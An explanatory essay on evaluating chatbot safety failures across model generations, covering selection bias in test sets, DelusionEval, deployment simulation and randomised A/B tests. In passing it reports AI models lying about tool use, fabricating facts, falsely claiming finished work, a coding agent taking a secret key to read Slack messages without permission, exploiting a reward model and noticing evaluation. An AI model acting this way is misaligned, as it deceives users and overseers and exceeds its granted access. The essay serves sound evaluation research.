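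Anthropic's May 2026 card for Opus 4.8 gives results on suicide and self-harm for single messages and synthetic conversations, but not for prefilled ones. Opus 4.8 responded appropriately in 58% of the synthetic conversations, and Opus 4.7 in 44%. With the claude.ai system prompt, these figures rose to 78% and 72%. Claude.ai users may therefore get considerably better responses than tests without the system prompt suggest.

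Anthropic keeps revising the test, so later scores below Opus 4.5's 86% don't show that Claude has become worse. Opus 4.6 scored 82% in its own system card, but *Section 8*, part of an outside summary of the later card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives it 64% and mentions updated graders. *Section 8* also gives 94% for Mythos Preview, which scored only 54% in the card for Opus 4.8. Changing the test can evidently move a score by more than the difference between two generations of models, so developers need to run the old and new models on the same version of a test and grade them in the same way.

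Comparisons within a single card are more reliable. In September 2026, Anthropic described Claude Opus 5.5's mental health results as comparable to Opus 5's.

### How selection favours the new model

Developers can bias a comparison of two models by building the test from one model's failures, even if they use the same test for both. Suppose they run the old model once on each of 1,000 prefixes. The model has a 5% chance of failing on each of 900 prefixes and a 60% chance on each of the other 100, so on average it fails 45 times in the first group and 60 times in the second. The developers keep those 105 prefixes as their test set.

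If they then rerun the old model on the test set, it fails 38 times on average (45 × 5% + 60 × 60%), or 36% of the time. By definition, it failed on all 105 the first time. The model hasn't changed, but many of the original failures were bad luck and are unlikely to recur. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

Now suppose a new model also fails on 10.5% of the 1,000 prefixes, but the ones it finds hard are unrelated to the ones the old model found hard. On the test set, it fails about 10.5% of the time. It looks more than three times better than the old model, even though users would see just as many failures. The other 895 prefixes show what the test set misses:

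| Prefixes | Old model, run again | New model |
|---|---|---|
| The 105 on which the old model first failed | 36.4% | 10.5% |
| The other 895 | 7.5% | 10.5% |
| All 1,000 | 10.5% | 10.5% |

The new model does worse on the prefixes that the developers left out, by just enough to cancel its advantage on the others.

We can write the bias as a formula. Let p be the old model's chance of failing on a given prefix and q the new model's, and let E stand for the average over all prefixes. The expected failure rates on the test set are:

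old model, run again = E[p²] / E[p] = E[p] + Var(p) / E[p]

new model = E[pq] / E[p] = E[q] + Cov(p, q) / E[p]

The variance, Var(p), is large when the old model fails much more often on some prefixes than on others. In the example, it adds 26 percentage points to the old model's rate. The covariance, Cov(p, q), is large when both models tend to fail on the same prefixes. It is zero in the example, so it adds nothing to the new model's rate. Successive models from the same developer probably share many weaknesses, so the bias is likely to be smaller in practice, but a developer can't know how much smaller without measuring it.

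The easiest remedy is to run the old model again, but this corrects only part of the error. The true cut in failures is zero. Comparing the new model's 10.5% with the original 100% suggests a cut of nearly 90%, and comparing it with the rerun still suggests 71%. The rerun removes only the effect of bad luck, and the test set still has too many of the prefixes on which the old model is especially likely to fail.

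To correct for that, developers can let both models choose the prefixes. They run each model once on all 1,000 and keep every prefix on which at least one fails, about 200 in total. They then compare the models using fresh runs on these prefixes, because the runs used for selection are biased. Each model fails about 23% of the time, so the test correctly rates them as equal. The developers need to repeat the selection for each new candidate, because a third model with the same overall failure rate but unrelated weaknesses would fail only about 10.5% of the time on this set and look better than both.

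Neither remedy shows how often the models fail overall. Measuring that takes a random sample of prefixes, on which both models would fail about 10.5% of the time. A random sample is inefficient when failures are rare, since 1,000 prefixes would contain about one example of a failure that occurs once in 1,000 responses. Developers can combine the approaches by testing all the prefixes on which the old model failed, plus a random sample of the rest, and weighting each group by its real share. In the example, even a modest sample of the other 895 prefixes would give some sign that the new model was failing in new places.

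The same bias could affect some published results. Anthropic found Opus 4.7 to be half as sycophantic about relationships as Opus 4.6, but Opus 4.6 may have written many of the conversations used in the test. In the suicide and self-harm test, the prefixes came from older Claude models, and Anthropic implies that it selected conversations with inappropriate responses. If Opus 4.1 or a close relative wrote them, selection may have lowered Opus 4.1's score of 36%. Selection is unlikely to explain the whole gap between that score and Opus 4.5's 91%, because Opus 4.5 also did much better in synthetic conversations, which weren't selected from an older model's failures in production.

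### DelusionEval

*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) gives a real example of how much scores can change when researchers run an old model again. The team, based mainly at Stanford, built a test from the transcripts of 18 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. These people had experienced "delusional spirals", in which a user and a chatbot reinforce each other's false or grandiose ideas.

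The researchers divided the transcripts into windows of up to 20 messages and chose those in which the chatbot had shown one of 16 behaviours, such as endorsing a delusion or expressing romantic feelings for the user, which gave them 589 different conversation histories. For each user message in a window, the model under test read the window up to that point and wrote the next reply. GPT-5.1 then checked the reply for the behaviour. For the next user message, the researchers returned to the original transcript, so the tested model never continued from its own replies.

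Most of the original replies came from GPT-4o, and the researchers included GPT-4o among the models they tested. These are the shares of replies showing each kind of behaviour:

| Behaviour | Original transcripts | GPT-4o, run again | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delusional | 86.2% | 50.3% | 15.6% |
| Sycophantic | 62.2% | 35.5% | about 21% |
| Romantic or personal attachment | 67.0% | 36.0% | 11.1% |
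| Facilitating harm | 11.7% | 6.7% | under 1% |

Rerunning GPT-4o, with no repair to the model, reduced every rate by 42% to 46%. GPT-5.4's apparent progress therefore depends heavily on the baseline. GPT-5.4 was about 66% less sycophantic than the original transcripts but only about 40% less than GPT-4o in the rerun. Even the 40% figure may overstate the progress, since the windows came mainly from GPT-4o's failures.

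Moore and colleagues expected the rerun to differ from the original transcripts because they had deliberately chosen harmful conversations. They say the difference could also have arisen because the original chatbot used a system prompt, memories of other conversations or a slightly different version of GPT-4o. Also, only 64% of the original replies are known to come from GPT-4o, while 26% came from unidentified models.

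If selection caused the whole difference, the rerun fairly measures how GPT-4o behaves after these prefixes, and the original rates reflect the choice of its worst moments. If missing memories or instructions caused it, the rerun understates how delusional the chatbot was with real users. An outside researcher can't easily tell which explanation is right, because that would require rerunning GPT-4o with everything the original app had given it.

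The length of the prefix also affects the results. When the researchers added 350 earlier messages, the rate of failing to discourage self-harm after a user expressed suicidal thoughts rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. Part of such an effect could come from the larger number of bad replies in a longer transcript, so they controlled for how often the chatbot had already shown the same behaviour. With that control, an extra 100 messages still raised the rate of delusional replies by about 4 percentage points but had no clear effect on sycophancy. A developer who tests only short prefixes may underestimate some failures in long conversations.

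Newer and larger models were not always better. Claude Opus 4.7 expressed attachment in 27.0% of replies, compared with 13.6% for the smaller and older Haiku 4.5. Qwen3.5-9B, a small model from Alibaba, was the least sycophantic, at 9.9%. But it discouraged users from harming themselves or others only 5.0% of the time, compared with 63.2% for GPT-5.4. A developer who looked only at sycophancy would have preferred Qwen3.5-9B to GPT-5.4 and missed how much less often it discouraged harm.

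The test has limitations besides having only 18 participants. In an earlier check, the grading method matched human labels 77.9% of the time. The researchers replaced real names with invented full names, sometimes including professional titles. These might look odd in a casual chat and suggest to a model that it is being tested.

### Whose conversations end up in the test

Anthropic gets its real conversations for prefilling from people who use the feedback button, so users decide which conversations are available before developers select any prefixes. Anthropic's instructions to Claude also influence who uses the button. In one version of the prompt published in Anthropic's *System prompts*, Claude is instructed to tell people who seem dissatisfied, or who are rude to it, that they can press the thumbs-down button. Users who complain are therefore more likely to hear about the button during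 the conversation.

This matters for sycophancy. Suppose 90% of users who receive sycophantic replies like them, 10% are annoyed, and the annoyed users are ten times as likely to send feedback. The annoyed users would supply 53% (100 / 190) of the sycophantic conversations the developer sees. A new model could score much better by improving in the cases that annoy people, while still flattering the other users as much as before. Developers can reduce this problem by reporting results separately for thumbs-up and thumbs-down conversations, but neither group includes people who never rate a conversation.

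The participants in *DelusionEval* came forward in a different way, described in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026). Some answered a survey about harm from chatbots, and others came through the Human Line Project, a support organisation for people whom AI has harmed emotionally. Journalists referred some of them. The researchers excluded eight non-English transcripts and any that showed no evidence of delusions.

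Most of these people, or their families, had come to see the conversations as harmful, often after something had gone badly wrong. Someone who still believes that a chatbot helped them discover a new law of physics has little reason to join a support group or answer a survey about harm. The same is true of the user who thanked the chatbot for its verdict on her sister, and if she rated the response, she probably gave it a thumbs up. Developers are more likely to find her conversation in a random sample of production traffic, if her settings allow them to use it and the grader recognises the fault without a complaint from her.

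## Forecasting and measuring the effect in deployment

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that had done well in testing, then withdrew it because it was sycophantic with real users. Since then, OpenAI has measured sycophancy in live traffic and has begun to forecast, before releasing a new model, how often it will misbehave.

### An update that passed its tests

OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. By Sunday, early use and user feedback had made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the system prompt that night to limit the harm quickly, and on Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

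OpenAI had already tried the update on a small number of users in an A/B test, and they seemed to like it. The test recorded thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between responses and patterns of use, all of which flattery can improve. The users probably did like the update, but nobody had measured whether it was sycophantic. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the positive results, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

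OpenAI may also have missed the problem because it tested the changes in the update separately. These included new uses of feedback, memory and fresher data, and each had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. In its first statement on the rollback, which Willison (2025) quotes, the company also blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

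OpenAI then added tests for sycophancy to its release process, and its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports results from before and after users had access to the new model. On a fixed set of messages that could elicit a bad response, the sycophancy score fell 64%, from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's faster version. In early A/B tests, OpenAI graded a random sample of live responses and found that sycophancy had fallen by 69% in responses to free users and 75% in responses to paying users.

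The fixed test therefore slightly understated the improvement in real use. In OpenAI's work on mental health, the test had overstated it, so a developer can't assume that the error always goes in the same direction.

The live figures are preliminary and show only relative changes. A 75% reduction could mean a fall from 4% of responses to 1%, or from 0.4% to 0.1%. OpenAI used a sycophancy score as a reward in training GPT-5, but GPT-5 also differed from GPT-4o in many other ways, so the training against sycophancy may explain only part of the reduction.

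### How deployment simulation works

Deployment simulation is meant to forecast, before a release, how often the new model will fail in use. Williams and colleagues describe five steps:

1. Pick user messages at random from recent production traffic, and keep each conversation up to and including that message.
2. Have the unreleased model write the next reply.
3. Search the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has named yet.
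4. Fix the grader's instructions for each known failure and count how often it occurs. That rate is the forecast.
5. After the release, run the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compare the results with the forecast.

The second step is the same as in the prefilling tests described earlier, but the conversations are sampled to match real use. Each topic, whether a family quarrel or a spreadsheet formula, appears only as often as people bring it to the chatbot. This avoids the bias of building a test from an older model's failures.

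Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with four GPT-5-series models from August 2025 to March 2026. They tracked 20 kinds of failure, from disallowed sexual content to the model claiming to have finished work it had not done. GPT-5 Thinking graded the last reply in each conversation.

The sample included only conversations from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It excluded business accounts and conversations with file attachments, so it would not have included the user who uploaded a screenshot of her sister's texts. Sycophancy was not one of the 20 failures. The closest were reinforcing delusional or manic beliefs and encouraging unhealthy emotional reliance on the chatbot.

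### How accurate the forecasts were

The researchers first checked whether the simulation could predict if a failure would become more or less common. They compared it with OpenAI's "challenging prompts", real prompts that had caused failures. In 13 cases, the rate of some kind of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The simulation predicted the right direction in 12 of them (92%), and the challenging prompts did so in 7 (54%).

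This comparison somewhat overstates the simulation's advantage. Three of the six misses by the challenging prompts concerned extremism, where no model failed on those prompts, so they could not predict a change in either direction. In the 14 cases with smaller changes, the simulation was right 8 times and the challenging prompts 9 times, which is not much better than chance.

The forecast rates also tracked the real ones, with a correlation of 0.91 across 60 combinations of failure and model. This was measured on a logarithmic scale, where a forecast that is double the real rate counts as the same error whether the failure is rare or common. Some of the correlation exists because some failures are always far more common than others. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5 in either direction,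 and forecasts were generally within a factor of 2 to 5 of the real rate.

Errors of this size matter when a developer wants to know whether a fix worked. Suppose training halves the rate of a failure. A forecast that is off by a factor of 1.5 could predict a cut of anywhere from 25% to 67%, and one that is off by a factor of 2 could predict no improvement.

For GPT-5.4, the researchers also compared the simulation with a simple forecast that each failure would stay as common as it had been under GPT-5.2. The simulation was closer for 11 of the 20 failures, but its average score was no better (p = 0.66). Many rates had barely changed, so the old rate was a good guess. The simulation was closer for 8 of the 11 failures whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only 3 of the 9 whose rate changed less.

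These are some of the forecasts for GPT-5.4, in failures per 100,000 replies:

| Failure | Real rate, GPT-5.2 | Forecast, GPT-5.4 | Real rate, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

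The simulation very accurately predicted the rise in lies about tools, such as made-up search results. Its worst error was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. The real rate was 21 times the forecast. The simulation predicted that calculator hacking would become about six times rarer, but it became three times as common. For emotional reliance, one of the failures closest to sycophancy, the real rate was three times the forecast.

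The simulation was better at finding a new failure than at forecasting how often failures occur. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1. When Williams and colleagues later simulated that release, their automated search found the behaviour, so OpenAI could have used the method to detect it in advance. This is encouraging, but it is only one case, and the failure was fairly common.

The forecasts for the earlier models were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the researchers registered forecasts before the release in March 2026, then improved the simulation and registered new ones on 20 April, a day before they looked at the results. After seeing the results, they also corrected an error that had made their method look better. Before the correction, the simulation had beaten the old rate for 12 of the 20 failures, with a p-value of 0.20.

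### Where the errors came from

A forecast can be wrong because users' conversations change after the release, or because the simulation doesn't reproduce the product accurately. To separate the two, Williams and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 again on prefixes from its own conversations after it was released:

forecast / real rate = (rate on old prefixes / rate on own prefixes) × (rate on own prefixes / real rate)

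The first fraction measures the effect of the change in prefixes. The second measures the effect of the environment, since the model and the prefixes are the same in the simulation and in real use. Suppose the forecast is 12 failures per 100,000, the rate on the model's own prefixes is 15 and the real rate is 30. The fractions are 12/15 = 0.8 and 15/30 = 0.5, so the forecast is 40% of the real rate, mostly because of the environment. The errors can also cancel out. If the old prefixes doubled the rate and the simulated environment halved it, the forecast would match the real rate by luck.

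For GPT-5.4, the environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect the main cause was that they generated replies through a different system from the one that serves ChatGPT, a mismatch they have since corrected.

That is good news, because developers can improve a simulation more easily than they can predict what users will do. However, the evidence that prefixes have a small effect comes from successive models in the same product. A new memory feature or a much more capable model could change people's conversations more than the move from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 did.

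### One reply at a time

Deployment simulation regenerates only the next reply, because the real user can't respond to the new one. Williams and colleagues found that simulating several turns didn't meaningfully improve their estimates, but they describe these experiments as preliminary.

The limit may matter more for sycophancy than for a failure such as calculator hacking, which can happen within one reply. In the simulation, the new model may have to continue a conversation in which the old model has already called the sister's silence manipulative. If the new model agrees, the grader counts a failure that might not have happened in real use, so the forecast may be too high.

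The forecast can also be too low, because a new model might be firm when it takes over a conversation but gradually become less firm over 20 turns of its own replies. Simulating the rest of the conversation could reveal this, but a simulated user that is too polite or too clear would introduce other errors.

### Simulating an agent's tools

Agents are harder to simulate because their next step can involve hundreds of actions. An agent may need to read files that have since changed or contact a service that was briefly unavailable. A developer can't safely let an unreleased model act on live systems, since it might cause the damage the test is meant to predict.

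Williams and colleagues used another language model to simulate the tools' responses. This simulator had access to the original session and past responses from the same tools. It could also run commands on a copy of the code from the right date and make read-only queries to network services. They tested this on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI's employees used Codex, its coding agent. A judge model was given a real and a simulated continuation and had to pick the real one. It picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had no extra information and 49.5% of the time when the simulator had all of it, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

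OpenAI used this method before releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, continued the same 54,218 internal Codex tasks. A monitor flagged severe misbehaviour 73 times for Sol and 34 times for Astra, a 53% drop. In one flagged case, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and without asking permission, it took a service's secret key and used it to read Slack messages.

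Both models received the same tasks, so differences between users can't explain the result. But the counts are small, and by a standard approximation the true reduction could be anywhere from about 30% to 70%. Searching for credentials became more common, even though most other kinds of misbehaviour became rarer. The simulation was a little less convincing than before: the judge picked the simulated continuation 42.6% of the time.

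Astra mentioned being evaluated in 9.6% of the tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. When OpenAI excluded tasks in which either model mentioned it, the reduction was about 57%, so stated awareness of being evaluated probably doesn't explain the improvement. OpenAI treats the results as evidence about internal use, since outside users may give Codex quite different tasks.

### Replaying public conversations

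Outside researchers can't sample a developer's production traffic, but they can replay public conversations. Williams and colleagues had three GPT-5-series models write new final replies to 100,000 conversations from the public WildChat dataset. Forecasts of failure rates based on these replies were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent ChatGPT conversations. In 63.9% of comparisons, the WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would have the lower rate of a given failure.

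The forecasts were more accurate than one might expect, given that the WildChat conversations date from 2023 and 2024. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) reports that about 67% of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages and 3% consisted only of a greeting. Individual forecasts could still be far off. Across the five models analysed, 95% of forecasts were within a factor of 11 of the real rate. Errors were about 37 times as large for the six failures most closely related to agents' work as for the others.

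Outsiders usually can't read a model's private reasoning, which makes some failures harder to grade. For misaligned behaviour such as lying about tools, Sheahan and Carroll found that the average error rose only from a factor of 3.6 to a factor of 4.0 when the grader couldn't see the reasoning. But errors for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled, presumably because a confident answer looks the same whether or not the model had doubts.

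They also had 15 models from four companies reply to 10,000 WildChat prompts, and asked GPT-5.4 to flag anything misaligned in the replies. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that audits models in synthetic conversations. The two methods ranked 53 of the 55 pairs of these models in the same order.

Synthetic conversations can evidently be good enough to rank models by their overall behaviour. But Sheahan and Carroll warn that both methods may only be measuring general quality, since a weak model tends to do many things badly. Agreement on the overall ranking is therefore little evidence that a synthetic test can measure how a fix affects one particular failure.

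### Comparing real traffic before and after

After the release, a developer can grade random samples of real conversations with the old and new models, using the same grader and instructions for both. OpenAI's graders have changed enough since GPT-5's release that Williams and colleagues had to recalculate GPT-5's scores on the challenging prompts before comparing it with later models. If the developer trained the new model with a grader, it should also check the results with a different grader or human reviewers, because the model may have learned to score well with the first grader in particular.

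This comparison shows whether users now encounter the failure less often, but not why. The rate can also change because the mix of conversations changes. In Anthropic's guidance study, conversations about relationships made up 12% of the total and had a sycophancy rate of 25%, which implies a rate of about 6.8% for the other topics combined. If the share of relationship conversations shrank, the overall rate would fall even if the model's rate on each topic stayed the same.

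Suppose new training reduces the rate in relationship conversations to 20%, but the developer takes the second sample in December, when family gatherings have raised the share of these conversations to 20%. The overall rate would be 0.2 × 20% + 0.8 × 6.8%, or about 9.4%. It would have gone up even though the model had improved. Reweighting the topics to their old proportions would fix this problem, but it wouldn't correct for people also asking harder questions within each topic.

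Drift can be large compared with the effect of a new model. Williams and colleagues found that the rate of a typical failure in the GPT-5 series varied more while a single model was in use than between one model and the next. They could not tell how much of this variation came from users, because OpenAI also updated system prompts and made other adjustments during those periods.

The effect of a changed system prompt can be mistaken for an effect of training. In April 2025, OpenAI changed GPT-4o's system prompt on a Sunday night and began replacing the model on Monday. Comparing its behavior on the previous Friday and the following Wednesday could not have separated the effect of the prompt change from the effect of the model change.

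Users also adapt to a new model. Someone who finds that it doesn't take her side in a family quarrel may argue longer, tell it less about her own part, or take her family problems to another chatbot. If the users most likely to press for agreement leave, sycophancy becomes rarer in the developer's traffic even if the model responds to every message as before.

### Randomised comparisons

A randomised comparison removes most of these problems. The developer randomly assigns each user to the old or the new model during the same weeks, so news, holidays and product changes affect both groups. If the system prompts are also the same, any difference between the groups beyond random variation is the effect of the new model as a whole.

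Meta's *CharacterFlywheel* paper is one of the fullest published accounts of such tests. It covers a chatbot that plays characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta typically gave the new and old models 10% of traffic each and compared them over seven days. Seven of the eight models it deployed after the public launch improved engagement.

The exception, version 12, had looked like the best of them in one offline test. On prompts from real users, Meta's reward model scored its responses above the previous version's 70.7% of the time, compared with 50% to 65% for successful versions. On internal prompts, it won only 43.7% of comparisons. With real users, engagement among those who used the chatbot fell by 2.9%. Meta concluded that training had exploited the reward model's mistakes. It now treats a win rate above 65%, or a large gap between results on users' prompts and internal ones,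 as a warning.

The engagement measure that fell is imperfect because it averages over only the people who used the chatbot during the test. Suppose half the users send 2 messages each and half send 20, for an average of 11. If a new model drives away all the light users, the average rises to 20, though nobody has sent more messages. Meta guards against this by also measuring how many days people use the chatbot, including people who never use it.

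The same problem can affect measurements of sycophancy. If users who object a lot abandon the new model, it will have easier conversations than the old one. A developer can check for this by taking conversation prefixes from both groups and having both models answer all of them.

A one-week test may also be too short, because people who enjoy flattery on the first day might distrust it after a month, or come to depend on it. To find out, a developer could keep a small, randomly chosen group of users on the old model for several months. The result also depends on what the developer measures. OpenAI ran A/B tests on both the GPT-4o update and GPT-5, but it reported grading live responses for sycophancy only for GPT-5.

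### Control models

A randomised comparison of the old and new models measures the combined effect of the synthetic scenarios and any other changes. Isolating the scenarios' effect requires a control model trained without them, which Anthropic's guidance study lacked. If the old model is sycophantic in 10% of conversations, the control in 7% and the new model in 5%, the scenarios account for two percentage points of the five-point drop and other changes account for three.

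Leaving the scenarios out of the full mixture can reveal a different effect from adding them to the old model, because the scenarios can interact with other changes. In OpenAI's April 2025 update, for example, changes that looked good separately may have caused harm together. A developer would need eight models (2³) to test every combination of three changes. Training one control without the scenarios takes far less compute, and the developer can use it to decide whether to keep them in this particular mixture.

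If the developer removes the scenarios without replacing them, the control gets less training. Replacing them with the same amount of ordinary data keeps the total equal, but the comparison then measures the scenarios' advantage over ordinary data. The developer should also train more than one model of each kind. Otherwise, even with millions of conversations, the developer can't tell whether the difference came from the scenarios or from random variation between training runs.

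Meta came fairly close to this design when it ran A/B tests on promising changes to its training methods and on complete new models, although its goal was engagement rather than removing a failure. A developer that doesn't want to give users a control model it expects to be worse can first compare the two models using deployment simulation. This would estimate the scenarios' effect on the next reply, but not on how users respond to it.

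### How many conversations it takes

The number of conversations a developer needs depends mainly on how rare the failure is. For an 80% chance of detecting a fall from p₁ to p₂ at the usual 5% significance level, the approximate number in each group is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

To detect a fall in the failure rate from 10 to 5 per 100,000 conversations, the developer needs about 470,000 conversations from each model. The old model's conversations would contain only about 47 failures, and the new model's about 24. OpenAI's samples had about 200,000 conversations from GPT-5.2 and 700,000 from GPT-5.4, which would give only about a 55% chance of detecting such a fall.

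A common failure is much easier to study. If sycophancy in relationship advice fell from 25% to 12.5%, about 150 relationship conversations per group would be enough to detect the drop. By Anthropic's figures, about 0.7% of users' conversations are requests for relationship guidance, so a random sample of about 21,000 conversations would contain about 150 of them.

These calculations assume a perfect grader and independent conversations. If the grader wrongly flags 10 of every 100,000 good conversations, the measured rates in the first example become about 20 and 15, and the developer needs 1.1 million conversations per group. If it wrongly flags 100, the developer needs 6.7 million. Repeated conversations with the same people also provide less information than an equal number with different people, because one user's habits can produce many similar failures.

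Very rare failures may not appear in a sample. If a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, the chance of seeing it in a sample of 1 million is 1 − (1 − 1/10,000,000)^1,000,000, or about 10%. For a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, the developer would need about 30 million conversations. OpenAI doesn't expect its simulations to measure anything rarer than about one in 200,000 messages.

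At a million conversations a day, a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations would happen about three times a month, which is serious if the failure is encouraging someone to harm themselves. Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling the conversations in which such failures are likely, then weighting the results to correct for the oversampling. If a developer could identify 1% of traffic that contained 90% of the failures, a million conversations from that portion would include about nine failures. The developer would still need to look for the other 10% of failures in conversations that gave no sign of risk.
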